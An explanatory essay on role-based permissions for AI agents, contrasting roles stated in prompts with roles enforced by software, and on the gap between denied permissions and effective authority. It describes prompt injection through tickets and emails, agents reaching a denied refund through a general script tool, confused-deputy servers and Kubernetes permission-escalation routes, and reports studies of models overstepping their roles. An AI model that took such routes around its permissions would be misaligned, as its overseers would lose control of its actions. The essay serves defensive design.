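# Role-based permissions for AI agents and how far labels such as viewer and editor limit them

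## Roles, permissions and agents that call tools

Role-based access control is a way to decide who may do what in a computer system. An administrator defines a few roles, such as viewer, editor and owner, specifies which operations each role permits, and assigns roles to people instead of granting each operation separately. Shared folders and code repositories commonly work this way. For example, an employee with view access to a folder can open its files but cannot change them.

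Organisations now give roles to AI agents too. An agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as looking up a customer's ticket, editing a document or sending an email, and other software carries them out. The label "viewer" suggests that an agent can look at things but do no harm. How far that is true depends on which permissions the role includes and what effects the agent can have by using them.

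### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. When the model selects an action, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as "read_ticket, number 4182". A separate program, the host, runs the operation and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce the next call or a final answer. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that "the model proposes"; its choice of a tool does not yet authorize the action. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

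To run the call, the host usually needs a credential, such as a key or token, that the ticket system or mail server accepts as proof of who is asking. When a clerk clicks "refund" in an accounts program, the program checks the person who chose the action. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's action may involve four different parties: the model that chooses the action, the user who wanted the task done, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. If the credential is a plain access key, the service can check only that the host has it.

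A tool's presence on an agent's list is therefore weak evidence that its use is authorised. Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the actions someone has authorised in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. A company may well connect an agent to a payroll tool that half of the agent's users have no right to use.

A model receives its instructions and its data in the same form and can mistake one for the other. If a tool returns a ticket, web page or email containing a sentence worded as an order, the model may follow it as though the user had written it, which is called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, because the stranger who wrote the email has no permissions in the system, yet the agent carries out the stranger's instructions with the user's permissions. An agent's permissions therefore matter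 even where everyone who uses the agent is honest.

### A workspace with twelve tools

In a hypothetical office workspace, a small company handles customer tickets, shared files and refunds. Its agent can have up to twelve tools.

| Tool | What it does | Viewer | Editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_ticket | opens a customer's support ticket | yes | yes |
| search_files | searches the shared files and returns matching text | yes | yes |
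| fetch_url | retrieves a web page | yes | yes |
| list_members | lists the people in the workspace | yes | yes |
| create_doc | creates a document | no | yes |
| edit_doc | changes a document | no | yes |
| comment | adds a comment to a ticket or document | no | yes |
| send_email | sends a message from the company's account | no | yes |
| share_file | gives someone access to a file | no | yes |
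| delete_doc | deletes a document | no | yes |
| run_script | runs a short program on the company's server | no | yes |
| issue_refund | pays money back to a customer | no | yes |

The owner role includes all twelve tools and the administrative powers to assign roles and decide which tools a role includes. None of the twelve tools gives the agent those powers.

### The role-based model

At the start of the 1990s, the US government's main security standard recognised two kinds of access control. Under one, whoever controls a file decides who else may use it. Under the other, designed for military secrets, the system compares a person's clearance with the label on the document. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), both at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argued that hospitals and banks often needed something else. These organisations, not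 their employees, own the records, and their main concern is who can perform which acts on them. Ferraiolo and Kuhn defined a role as a set of transactions that its members may carry out. For example, a doctor can prescribe but cannot pass that right on to a nurse, and a pharmacist can dispense but not prescribe.

They used "transaction" to mean a procedure together with the data it touches, and their banking example shows why they wanted more than "read" and "write". A teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects an entry need the same read and write access to the same files. The teller and supervisor differ in the procedure they run and the values they enter. An agent's tools are often transactions of this sort. Permission to call issue_refund, for example, is much narrower than permission to write to the accounts.

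Ferraiolo and Kuhn set out three rules. A person can carry out a transaction only if they have an active role, the organisation has authorised them for that role, and the role includes the transaction. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a role limits what a person can do without entitling them to do all of it. In their example, a trainee may hold the role of supervisor while further restrictions keep the trainee from some of what supervisors normally do.

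The notation in common use comes from Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. Their model has a set of users U, a set of roles R, a set of permissions P and a set of sessions S. A user is ordinarily a human being, though they remarked even then that the idea could stretch to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". A permission approves a particular kind of access to one or more resources, a resource being anything the system protects, such as a file, a ticket or a bank account. A session is a stretch of work during which one user has some of their roles switched on. Two relations tie the sets together:

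UA ⊆ U × R (user assignment: which users have which roles)

PA ⊆ P × R (permission assignment: which permissions belong to which roles)

Each is a set of pairs. A user can have many roles and a role many users, and the same goes for permissions. Write perms(r) for the permissions that PA attaches to role r, and roles(s) for the roles active in session s. The session's permissions are then the union over its active roles, meaning everything that at least one of them includes:

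perms(s) = ⋃ perms(r), over all r in roles(s)

If each tool counts as one permission, a session in the workspace with both the viewer and editor roles active has twelve permissions, because the viewer's four tools are already among the editor's twelve. Adding the viewer role to an agent that is already an editor therefore restricts nothing. Permissions in this model only grant access, so adding a role never removes any. To forbid something, the administrator must take a role away or write a separate constraint.

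The other way to narrow a session is to leave the stronger role inactive. In the basic model the user makes that choice, so an agent acting as the user decides which of its own roles to activate. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system, Skilder, in which the agent begins with a catalogue of roles and takes on the one its task requires. A router blocks calls to tools outside the roles the agent has taken on, so an agent with only "Tier 1 Support" cannot make an administrator's call. This limits what the agent can do at any given moment, but over a whole task it can use the permissions of every role it is free to take on, which could include every role in the catalogue.

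Roles can also inherit from one another. If r′ ≤ r means that r is the senior of the two roles or the same role, then perms(r) takes in every permission that PA attaches to any r′ ≤ r. For the workspace this gives

perms(viewer) ⊆ perms(editor) ⊆ perms(owner)

and the administrator need attach only eight tools to the editor directly, since the other four arrive by inheritance. Nothing in the model requires a single ladder. Sandhu and colleagues give the case of a project supervisor who inherits from both the programmer and the test engineer, neither of whom has the other's permissions. They also describe systems where an operator can reach every resource but cannot change anyone's permissions, while a security officer can change permissions and reach no resources. Their own design keeps administrative permissions in separate roles. A viewer-editor-owner ladder does the opposite and stacks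 the power to change the rules on top of the power to do everything else.

Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn merged their models of role-based access control in 2000, and the result became a US industry standard in 2004, according to NIST's timeline.

### Two ladders in use

Permissions on Google's cloud platform take the form service.resource.verb. For example, compute.instances.stop lets its holder stop a virtual machine. According to Google Cloud's *Roles overview*, the basic roles are now Reader, Writer and Admin, and the more familiar Viewer, Editor and Owner remain available as "legacy basic roles". In each set, the first role covers actions that don't change the system's state, the second adds actions that do, and the third adds further permissions. Administrators can grant roles to people and to service accounts, which are the identities that programs run under.

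A role's name is only a rough guide to its permissions. Some Google services give extra permissions to anyone who holds a legacy role, so a Viewer may have more permissions than the Viewer role lists. An Admin, however, cannot change the payment details for billing. In roles that customers define, the title need not be unique, and anyone with the right to edit the role can change it. Access policies refer to a separate identifier, so the title is a role label, a name for people to read, and has no effect on what the system permits.

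GitHub, the code-hosting service, originally had three repository roles: read, write and admin. GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* (2019) explains that a project that wanted help sorting bug reports had to give the helper full power to modify the source code. GitHub therefore added triage, which lets people open and close issues without write access to the code, and maintain, which sits between write and admin. Packt's *Role-based access* describes the resulting five roles, each of which adds to the one before. Read covers viewing and copying the code, triage adds managing issues, write adds changing the code, maintain adds some settings, and admin adds everything else, including destructive actions. It also notes that the read role allows more than its name suggests, since a reader can open issues and comment on them. An agent with the read role can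 therefore publish text.

A deploy key, a credential attached to a repository itself, also gives access to it without a role. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* warns that anyone who has the private half of the key can keep using it after the organisation has removed them.

### Roles over an agent and roles held by an agent

A role held by an agent determines what the agent may do to data and services, while a role over an agent determines what a person may do with it, such as build it, change its instructions or start it. The similar phrases "the agent has a viewer role" and "she has a viewer role on the agent" therefore mean different things.

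Agent Studio, a product of the data company Cloudera, gives users roles that determine what they can do with agents. According to Cloudera's *Managing user access with Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*, a Contributor can create, edit, deploy and delete agent workflows. Cloudera calls the Viewer role read-only, but a Viewer can also test workflows that others have deployed, which runs them. If a workflow includes a tool that sends email, a Viewer's test may well send one, even though the Viewer has changed nothing in Agent Studio.

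*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives an example from network operations of a role that limits what the agent itself can do. The role grants separate rights for each tool: reader rights on the service that maps the network plus one further named operation, viewer rights on the gateway to the devices, and reader rights on the workflow engine. The system also sets maximum permissions for each agent that no inherited role can raise.

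In the twelve-tool workspace, viewer and editor are roles held by the agent. An employee has a separate role, which can be lower than that of the agent they are using.

### Least privilege and privilege separation

The standard guide to how much a role should contain is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. They were thinking about accidents as much as attacks. A program with few privileges can do little damage when it goes wrong, and if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

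Roles make the principle of least privilege easier to follow but don't guarantee it. Sandhu and colleagues note that a security officer can configure roles in a way that violates it, and a violation is almost unavoidable when there are only a few roles, each adding permissions to the one below. Suppose the workspace's agent reads tickets, looks up answers in the shared files and replies with a comment. It needs read_ticket, search_files and comment. The viewer role lacks comment, so the agent must be an editor, which gives it nine tools it doesn't need, including delete_doc and issue_refund. Before 2019, people who helped sort bugs on GitHub likewise had to be given more permissions than they needed.

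Agents also make least privilege harder to apply. Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe applying it as identifying the user's job, working out the minimum set of privileges the job requires, and confining the user to that set. The second step is hard when nobody knows in advance how an agent will do the job. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to an outside service, which requires permission to disclose them. The minimum set of privileges depends on which method the agent chooses, and it may not choose until it is partway through the job.

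Privilege separation applies the same idea inside a program. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program, into a small part with special privileges, called the monitor, and a larger part without them. The larger part handles all network traffic, where an attack is most likely to arrive. For any privileged operation, it must send a request to the monitor, which checks the request against a list of what is allowed at that stage of the login and then performs the operation itself. For example, the monitor will sign a message with the server's secret key but never reveal the key. An attacker who takes over the larger part gains only the ability to send requests to the monitor. Provos (2002), in an earlier *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, called the technique orthogonal to role-based security, meaning that a designer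 can use either alone or add separation to a system that already has roles.

Saltzer and Schroeder's "separation of privilege" is easily confused with privilege separation. The principle is that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, and deceiving one of them is not enough to open the lock. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as would a workspace in which issue_refund paid out only after a manager had confirmed the amount. OpenSSH's monitor, by contrast, checks a request and acts on it without a second party's approval. A third term, separation of duty, refers to rules that stop one party from performing certain combinations of actions, such as both initiating and authorising a payment.

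## A role stated in a prompt and a role enforced by software

Role-based access control relies on a program to refuse everything outside a role's permissions, but an agent's role can be recorded where no program enforces it. Suppose the company in the workspace example decides that its agent is a viewer, but the agent writes a call to delete_doc, either by mistake or because a ticket contained an instruction to do so. Whether the document is deleted depends on where the company recorded the role.

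### Six places to record "viewer"

The easiest place to state an agent's role is the prompt, the text that a model reads before it starts work. A developer writes "You are a viewer. Do not change any documents", and the model may well comply. If the model calls delete_doc anyway, the host runs the call as usual, because it does not enforce instructions in the prompt.

A developer can also put a hint in a tool's description. In the Model Context Protocol, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the host that calls them. A server can mark a tool with readOnlyHint to indicate that the tool doesn't modify its environment. Three other hints cover whether a change is destructive, whether a repeated call is harmless and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If a tool has no hints, a client should assume the worst on all four counts. Model Context Protocol's *Tools*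 (2026), part of the current specification, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server.

Even an honest hint describes the tool and not the agent's role. If the server correctly marks delete_doc as destructive, a viewer agent can still call it. The client may behave differently, however, since many clients use hints to decide when to ask a person for confirmation. A false read-only hint can therefore do harm, because the client may skip a confirmation it would have requested. In a March post on these annotations, the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recall that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client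 could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer wanted clients to ignore untrusted hints. The maintainers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. They distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which enforce one, and assign contracts to the authorisation layer or the software that runs the tools.

The company could instead leave delete_doc off the list of tools that the host shows the model. The model will then rarely call it, but it can still write a name that isn't on the list, perhaps one it found in a document. If the host looks up names among all twelve tools, the deletion goes ahead. If it looks only among the viewer's four, the call fails as an unknown tool, and the host is in effect checking permissions. The Model Context Protocol lets a server tailor its list to the permissions that come with the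 request, but it also requires servers to implement access controls, so a server that returns a short list must still check the calls.

A check on each call compares the tool's name with the permissions of the session. In the notation of the role-based model, with each tool counted as one permission, the host runs a call c in session s only if

tool(c) ∈ perms(s)

The viewer's permitted set does not include delete_doc, so the host rejects the call and returns an error message to the model. The model may then apologise, try something else or repeat the call, but the document will not be deleted as long as every attempt goes through the check.

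Checking permissions on each request has mattered more since July 2026, when a revision of the Model Context Protocol dropped its built-in sessions. Every request is now independent, and a server that has to remember something between calls gives the model an explicit handle to pass back (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the specification's example, the handle identifies a shopping basket. Under its guidance, servers should treat the handle as a name and check on every call whether the caller may use that basket. Otherwise, an agent that came across another customer's basket number could add items to that customer's basket.

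The role can also be built into the credential. If the host holds a key that the file service accepts only for reading, the service rejects the deletion even when a bug in the host lets the call through. This works only if the key grants no more access than the role does. If the host uses one full-access key for both viewers and editors, the service treats such a call as valid and deletes the file.

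Finally, the document can have its own access list, which names the people and programs that may open, change or delete it. The file service checks the list however a request arrives. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for roles on its developer platform, where the same permissions apply to the web dashboard and the programming interface. A person who lacks a permission finds the matching button disabled and cannot get around this by sending the request from a program. An access list works only if the service can identify who is making the request. If the agent signs in as the employee it is working for, the service applies the employee's permissions and the agent's own role has no effect.

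Role labels also appear in logs, where they don't restrict anything and are sometimes wrong. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies 3.8% of the problems that developers reported in these systems as role issues. In 30 cases the system failed to assign a valid role. In six it ran correctly but stored the wrong label, for example by recording a user's messages as the assistant's, so an auditor relying on those records would have misread who did what.

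### What an enforcement point needs

An enforcement point is software outside the model that checks each call and can refuse it. Its refusals limit the agent only if every call passes through it, the agent cannot alter it, and it is small enough for people to verify. Security engineers have called a component with these properties a reference monitor since the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include two of these ideas, as complete mediation (check every access) and economy of mechanism (keep the design simple and small).

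The workspace could easily fail the first condition. Suppose the company takes delete_doc away from the editor role but leaves run_script, and scripts on the company's server can reach the shared files directly. The host checks whether the agent may run a script, but it doesn't check any deletions the script makes.

Failures of the second condition tend to be less visible. If the company keeps its table of roles in a shared document, an editor agent can change the table with edit_doc. An agent can also change its role if the host gets the role from the model. For instance, a developer might ask the model to include its role in the arguments of each call, and the model could then gain an owner's permissions by writing "owner". The host should take the role from its own record of the session.

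A lookup does well on the third condition. Twelve tools and three roles make 36 combinations, and a programmer can test them all in an afternoon. A language model that judges whether each call suits a viewer may catch calls the lookup misses, but nobody can test it on every call it might receive.

A role stated only in a prompt arguably meets the first condition, since the model writes every call and has the instruction in its context. It fails the other two because text the model reads later can change how it applies the instruction, and because no one can verify in advance what the model will do. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often models keep to a stated role.

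### What happens when the role is only text

In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) measured how far a role's name limits what a model does. Their benchmark, RoleCapBench, has 1,568 multiple-choice questions from New York State school tests and British-style A-level exams, divided equally among four levels. They assigned six roles, ranging from kindergarten student to university teacher, to three small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and measured accuracy on questions above each role's level. Guessing among the four options would score about 0.25, and declining to answer would score 0.

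| Prompt | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role name only | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Knowledge beyond the role forbidden | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Told to answer "idk" beyond the role | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

With no role, the models scored 0.89, 0.92 and 0.86 on the whole benchmark, so naming a role alone made little difference. Qwen solved an Algebra II problem by substitution while in the role of a kindergarten student. Two larger Gemma models were no better at staying within the role. Explicit limits helped Gemma and Qwen, although asking for "idk" also lowered Gemma's accuracy on questions within its role from 0.91 to 0.79. Neither instruction had much effect on OLMo. The researchers could restrain it only by writing the start of its answer, with a reminder of the role and its limits. Its accuracy on questions above the role then fell to 0.25, but its accuracy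 on questions it was supposed to answer also fell, from 0.88 to 0.51.

RoleCapBench tests personas, such as a kindergartener, rather than permissions. No rule forbids a kindergartener to know calculus, so a model could reasonably take the role as an instruction about tone. Still, the finding that a role's name doesn't reliably convey what the role excludes seems to apply to permissions too. A model that knows only the word "viewer" has to guess whether a viewer may comment on a ticket, which the workspace forbids for viewers but GitHub allows for readers.

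*Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of actual permissions. It used two collections of questions about databases, Spider and BIRD, and gave each database four roles: one could read everything, one only some tables, one only selected columns, and the last very little. The model received the question, the database's structure and the role's permissions. It had to write a database query if the role allowed the answer and reply "Access Denied" if not.

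OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with no worked examples in its prompt, refused 71% of the Spider questions it should have refused. Mistral-7B, a smaller open model, refused only 56%. When one model wrote the query and a second model, the verifier, compared it with the policy, the proportions rose to 86% and 84%. After training on examples from Spider, Mistral-7B reached an F1 score of 0.93 on Spider but only 0.66 on BIRD, whose databases it had not trained on. F1 combines the proportion of refusals that were correct with the proportion of necessary refusals that the model made.

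Longer policies made every method worse. On BIRD, F1 fell from 0.81 with short policies to 0.63 with long ones for a single GPT model, and from 0.90 to 0.69 with a verifier. This matters for companies because their policies are usually long. *OrgAccess* (Sanyal, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests the same difficulty, with 40 types of permission and up to five applying to one request. According to Klisura and colleagues, it showed that even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled when several rules interacted.

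These models are old, and current ones would surely score higher. But the researchers obtained the correct answers with a deterministic program, which compared the tables and columns each query needed with those the role could see. A database can make the same comparison before it returns any data. For permissions of this kind, asking even a current language model to enforce the rule replaces an exact method with an approximate one.

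Training a model specifically to respect roles leaves much the same gap. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, invented organisations with 20 roles and wrote the requester's role into the text of each request. They trained some models to decide whether to grant a request and others to answer or refuse it directly. On the dataset they adapted from existing instructions, the most accurate classifier was right 90% of the time but granted 19% of unauthorised requests. The models trained to answer or refuse directly granted between 24% and 34%. Most of the best classifier's errors were requests it should have refused, which the accuracy figure alone doesn't show.

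### Users who push and colleagues who overstep

In those experiments, the model received one request at a time. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested models in conversations with simulated users who had plausible reasons to want something the role ruled out. For example, a student with an assignment due in an hour wants the answer, but the tutor has been instructed to give hints. The name comes from fuzzing, which finds faults in software by feeding it many varied inputs. The researchers wrote specifications, each with four principles, for a tutor, a financial adviser, a job interviewer, a hostile game character and a web agent that handles customer records under company policies. Three models played each role in 240 conversations of eight turns, and another model judged every reply.

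Qwen3-32B clearly breached the tutor's rule on academic integrity in 83.6% of conversations and the interviewer's rule on structured assessment in 81.1%. As the web agent, it often broke the rule on hierarchy, roughly that company policy outranks the employee's requests. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the same rule when the employee built rapport or common ground and tried to steer the work. Ghate and colleagues suggest that a model trained to be helpful tends to side with the user when the user's goal conflicts with the role. Training can also have the opposite effect. When a player signalled a wish to stop, Qwen and Gemma often carried on as the hostile character, while Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped the character in 73% of conversations.

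These percentages come from a system that searched for breaches, so they are not failure rates for ordinary use. As each campaign went on, the system spent more of its conversations on variations of those that had already produced a breach. The breaches are mostly real, since the system's judge agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with one another (76% against 77%). What matters for permissions is that the breaches took little pressure. The simulated users did not use specialised attack techniques, and the first violation typically came between the second and fifth turn.

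Agents also step outside their roles when no user is pushing them to. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, several agents develop software together, and each agent's prompt states its duties and its title, such as chief executive, programmer or reviewer. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines role overstepping as doing work that another agent was instructed to do. For example, a reviewer oversteps if it rewrites code it was supposed to comment on. On a set of 1,200 software tasks, at least one agent overstepped in 42.7% of tasks in ChatDev, running on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and in 25.3% in MetaGPT, running on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

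In ChatDev, tasks where agents overstepped their roles had quality scores about 21% lower and took 86% longer, although harder tasks may cause both the overstepping and the poor results. Overstepping was rarer with larger models but still occurred in 35.8% of tasks with a 14-billion-parameter model.

Several remedies reduced overstepping in ChatDev. Examples of good and bad behaviour in the prompt lowered the rate to 25.9% of tasks, and a second model that checked each response and asked for a new one lowered it to 15.3%. Yang and colleagues' own method lowered it to 7.8%. When a detector finds signs of overstepping, the method adjusts the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, had earlier trained models to keep their behaviour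 close to their own role description and away from the others'. In their tests the rate fell from 46.4% to 8.4% with Qwen and from 43.4% to 0.2% with Llama. They describe role constraints in prompts as "soft" and say these constraints weaken over long exchanges.

The Llama result shows that training can nearly eliminate the problem in one setting. For the reviewer that rewrites code, though, a developer can more simply let the reviewer's session comment on files but not change them. The reviewer may still propose a rewrite in a comment, and the programmer may still paste it in, but only the programmer's agent can change the file.

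### The case for stating the role anyway

A role stated in a prompt can cover actions that no rule anticipated. Suppose the company gives its agent the comment tool so that it can answer customers on their tickets. The permission allows both a comment that explains the refund policy and one that promises a refund the company never approved. An administrator could try to write rules for promises, legal advice and remarks about other customers, but would always miss some cases. Stating in the prompt that the agent answers questions and makes no commitments covers much of this at once, because the model can apply the statement to cases its developer never thought of.

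People who use strong models commonly find that they usually follow such instructions when nobody is trying to make them do otherwise, which is why prompts are worth writing. The experiments here neither confirm nor refute this, because they used small or older models, and RoleFUZZER deliberately put its models under pressure. Still, it is encouraging that explicit limits worked better than bare titles for two of the three models in RoleCapBench, and that the larger models in ChatDev overstepped less.

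Usual compliance is a weaker property than it sounds when an agent works all day. Suppose a model breaks its stated role in one task out of 1,000. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n tasks is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which is about 63% for n = 1,000. Independence is also a generous assumption. Breaches are likely to cluster in the tasks where the user wants something the role excludes, and a person who plants an instruction in a ticket can choose whatever wording works best. For a badly phrased comment, one failure in 1,000 may be tolerable. For delete_doc or issue_refund it may not be, and those are the actions a lookup can refuse every time.

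A company that states an agent's role in the prompt and also enforces it in software should generate the prompt's wording from the same record that the enforcement point reads. Otherwise the two will stop matching when people edit one and forget the other. If the prompt gives the role as editor but the host enforces viewer permissions, the agent will tell a customer that it is correcting the document before finding that it can't. If the prompt gives the role as viewer but the host allows all twelve tools, the mistake is harder to notice, because the restriction appears to work until the model doesn't follow the prompt.

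## Being denied a permission and being unable to cause the result

If the company removes issue_refund from the editor role and enforces the change correctly, its editor agent can never run that tool. The agent may still be able to pay out money, depending on what its other eleven tools can do.

### Permission and authority

Mark Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, distinguished a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions determine what the program may do to things it can reach directly, such as a file it may open. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, directly or through other programs it may contact. In Miller's example, Alice and Bob are programs on a Unix computer. Alice has permission to write to the file that lists the computer's user accounts. Bob lacks that permission but may send Alice messages. If Alice writes whatever text Bob requests, Bob has the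 authority to write to the file without having the permission.

Bob's authority depends on both the permissions and how Alice behaves. If a programmer changes Alice to accept only certain requests, Bob's authority shrinks, although everyone's permissions stay the same. An administrator who looks only at the table of permissions can't see the difference. Miller and Shapiro (2003), in *Paradigm Regained*, noted that the principle of least privilege is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean granting the fewest permissions or the least authority. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, proposed formal definitions of both terms.

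Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, apply a similar distinction to AI agents. They represent a permission as a pair: an operation and the resource it acts on, such as "pay" and "company account". An agent's effective authority at time t is the set of pairs it can cause the system to perform at t, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. Write auth(s, t) for the effective authority of session s, and treat each tool in perms(s) as the operation it performs. Then the two halves of this section's title are different statements about an operation p:

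denied: p ∉ perms(s)

unable: p ∉ auth(s, t) at any time t during the session

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses "effective authority" differently, to mean what an agent is currently authorised to do, and has a separate symbol for what the agent is technically capable of. In one of its examples, a research agent could construct a valid request to a stockbroker but has no authority to place orders. By Parkinson and colleagues' definition, the agent has that authority if the broker would carry out its request.

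### The missing premise

People who trust a role to prevent some result are relying on an argument like this:

1. The role lacks permission p.
2. The enforcement point checks every call and refuses those outside the role.
3. Therefore, the agent cannot bring about what p allows.

The first two statements show only that the agent cannot use p itself. The conclusion follows only if no permitted action or series of permitted actions leads to the same result.

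How much the argument relies on this premise depends on what "every call" means in the second statement. If the payment service looked up the agent's role before every payment, whichever program sent the request, the agent would have few other routes to a payment. More often, the host checks the agent's tool calls but doesn't monitor the payments, and the payment service checks a key but doesn't receive the agent's role.

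The company also has to decide what counts as the same result. An editor agent without issue_refund can still email the accounts clerk to request a refund, and the clerk may pay it. Parkinson and colleagues' definition doesn't cover this case, since the clerk is not part of the system. That seems reasonable if the clerk checks each request, but if the clerk approves everything, the agent can in practice issue refunds. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, but people who approve nearly everything may not be reading closely.

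### A general-purpose tool

Suppose issue_refund is a short program on the company's server. It checks that the refund is no larger than the original purchase, reads the payment key from the server's settings and sends a request to the payment service. The run_script tool runs any program the agent writes, on the same server and under the same account, so a script can read the key too. An editor that has lost issue_refund but kept run_script faces these checks:

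| Check | Call to issue_refund | Script that requests a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Host: is the tool in the role? | no, so the host refuses the call | yes, so the host runs the script |
| Refund program: is the amount within the purchase price? | never reached | never reached |
| Payment service: is the key valid? | never reached | yes, so the service pays |

The money still leaves the account, even though the host and the payment service both work as designed. Denying the permission therefore does not limit what the agent can do. It may even allow a larger loss, because issue_refund limited the amount and a script may have no such limit.

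An agent can take this route without being malicious or under attack. If a model is told to refund a customer and issue_refund fails, it may look for another way to finish the task. Models also don't reliably choose the tool with fewer privileges, even when it would be enough. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than they needed over 30% of the time.

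A user can forbid Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read a particular file, but the agent may still be able to open it another way. The software around the model enforces the rule. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rule covers the agent's built-in file tools and the common file commands that the software recognises, but not a Python script that opens the file itself. Rules against particular commands are also limited because they match the text of a command, and the agent can often start the same program with different text. Anthropic therefore recommends adding a sandbox, in which the operating system blocks access to the file for every process the agent starts. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the file tools and the command line reach the same files, and a control on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

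A sandbox works because it places the check at a point that every route to a result passes through. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) warn that checking only tool calls can leave gaps, and they consider the choice of which layer to check an open research problem. For an agent that operates a web browser, rules about clicks and keystrokes would make little sense, because the same click can do almost anything. They describe a system called ceLLMate that checks the messages the browser sends to websites, since the agent's actions on a site end up in those messages however it operates the page.

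The company could also reduce what a script can reach. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The cp command receives the names of two files and opens them itself, so it needs access to any file its user might name. With cat, the user's command shell can open the two files and hand them over, so cat needs access to nothing else. Similarly, the host could run each script under an account that has no credentials and can open only the files for the current task. The script could still total a spreadsheet but could not find the payment key.

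### A tool server with a stronger credential

A tool's credential can also give it more power than its name suggests. Suppose the viewer's search_files tool runs on a server whose key lets it read, change and delete every file. The viewer can only request searches, so it can't change anything if the server's program only searches. The program, rather than any permission, sets that limit. The server is in Alice's position and the viewer in Bob's. If the program passes search text to a database that also accepts commands to change data, the viewer may be able to edit records by submitting a search.

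*AI Identity* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of servers that use the Model Context Protocol. An agent that logs in to such a server can use all its tools without a separate credential check for each, and the tools share the server's privileges. Even when the login is sound, the agent can therefore have far more power than anyone intended. The server may then become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own permissions.

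Parkinson and colleagues report that if a user connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of access token that covers all their repositories, the agent gets about 40 tools. Sixteen of them can make changes, and the token lets the agent use them on any repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools. A company might well call this agent a viewer of one repository, but the token doesn't restrict it to reading or to that repository.

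Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across a group of machines, has documented several ways that users can get around a denied permission. An administrator can let someone start programs in one section of the system, called a namespace, without letting them read the passwords and keys stored there. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* explains that the first permission implicitly includes the second, because a new program can load those secrets. The program can also run under any service account (an identity for programs) in the namespace, so the person who starts it can use the permissions of every such account. The guide advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak.

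The standard Kubernetes role called view lets its holder see most objects in a namespace but not the secrets. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains that anyone who read the secrets would obtain service account credentials and could then act as those accounts. Withholding the secrets therefore blocks one way for a viewer to do things the role doesn't permit.

### Permission to change permissions

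The argument's first premise, that the role lacks p, describes the role at a single moment. An agent that can edit roles can add p to its own role and then use it, and the enforcement point will correctly allow the call.

Kubernetes lets users create or change a role only if they already have every permission in it, and the same condition applies when they assign a role. Three permissions get around these limits: escalate lets users add permissions they lack to a role, bind lets them assign a role that includes such permissions, and impersonate lets them act as someone else. An administrator who checks only whether an agent's role includes "delete" could overlook any of the three.

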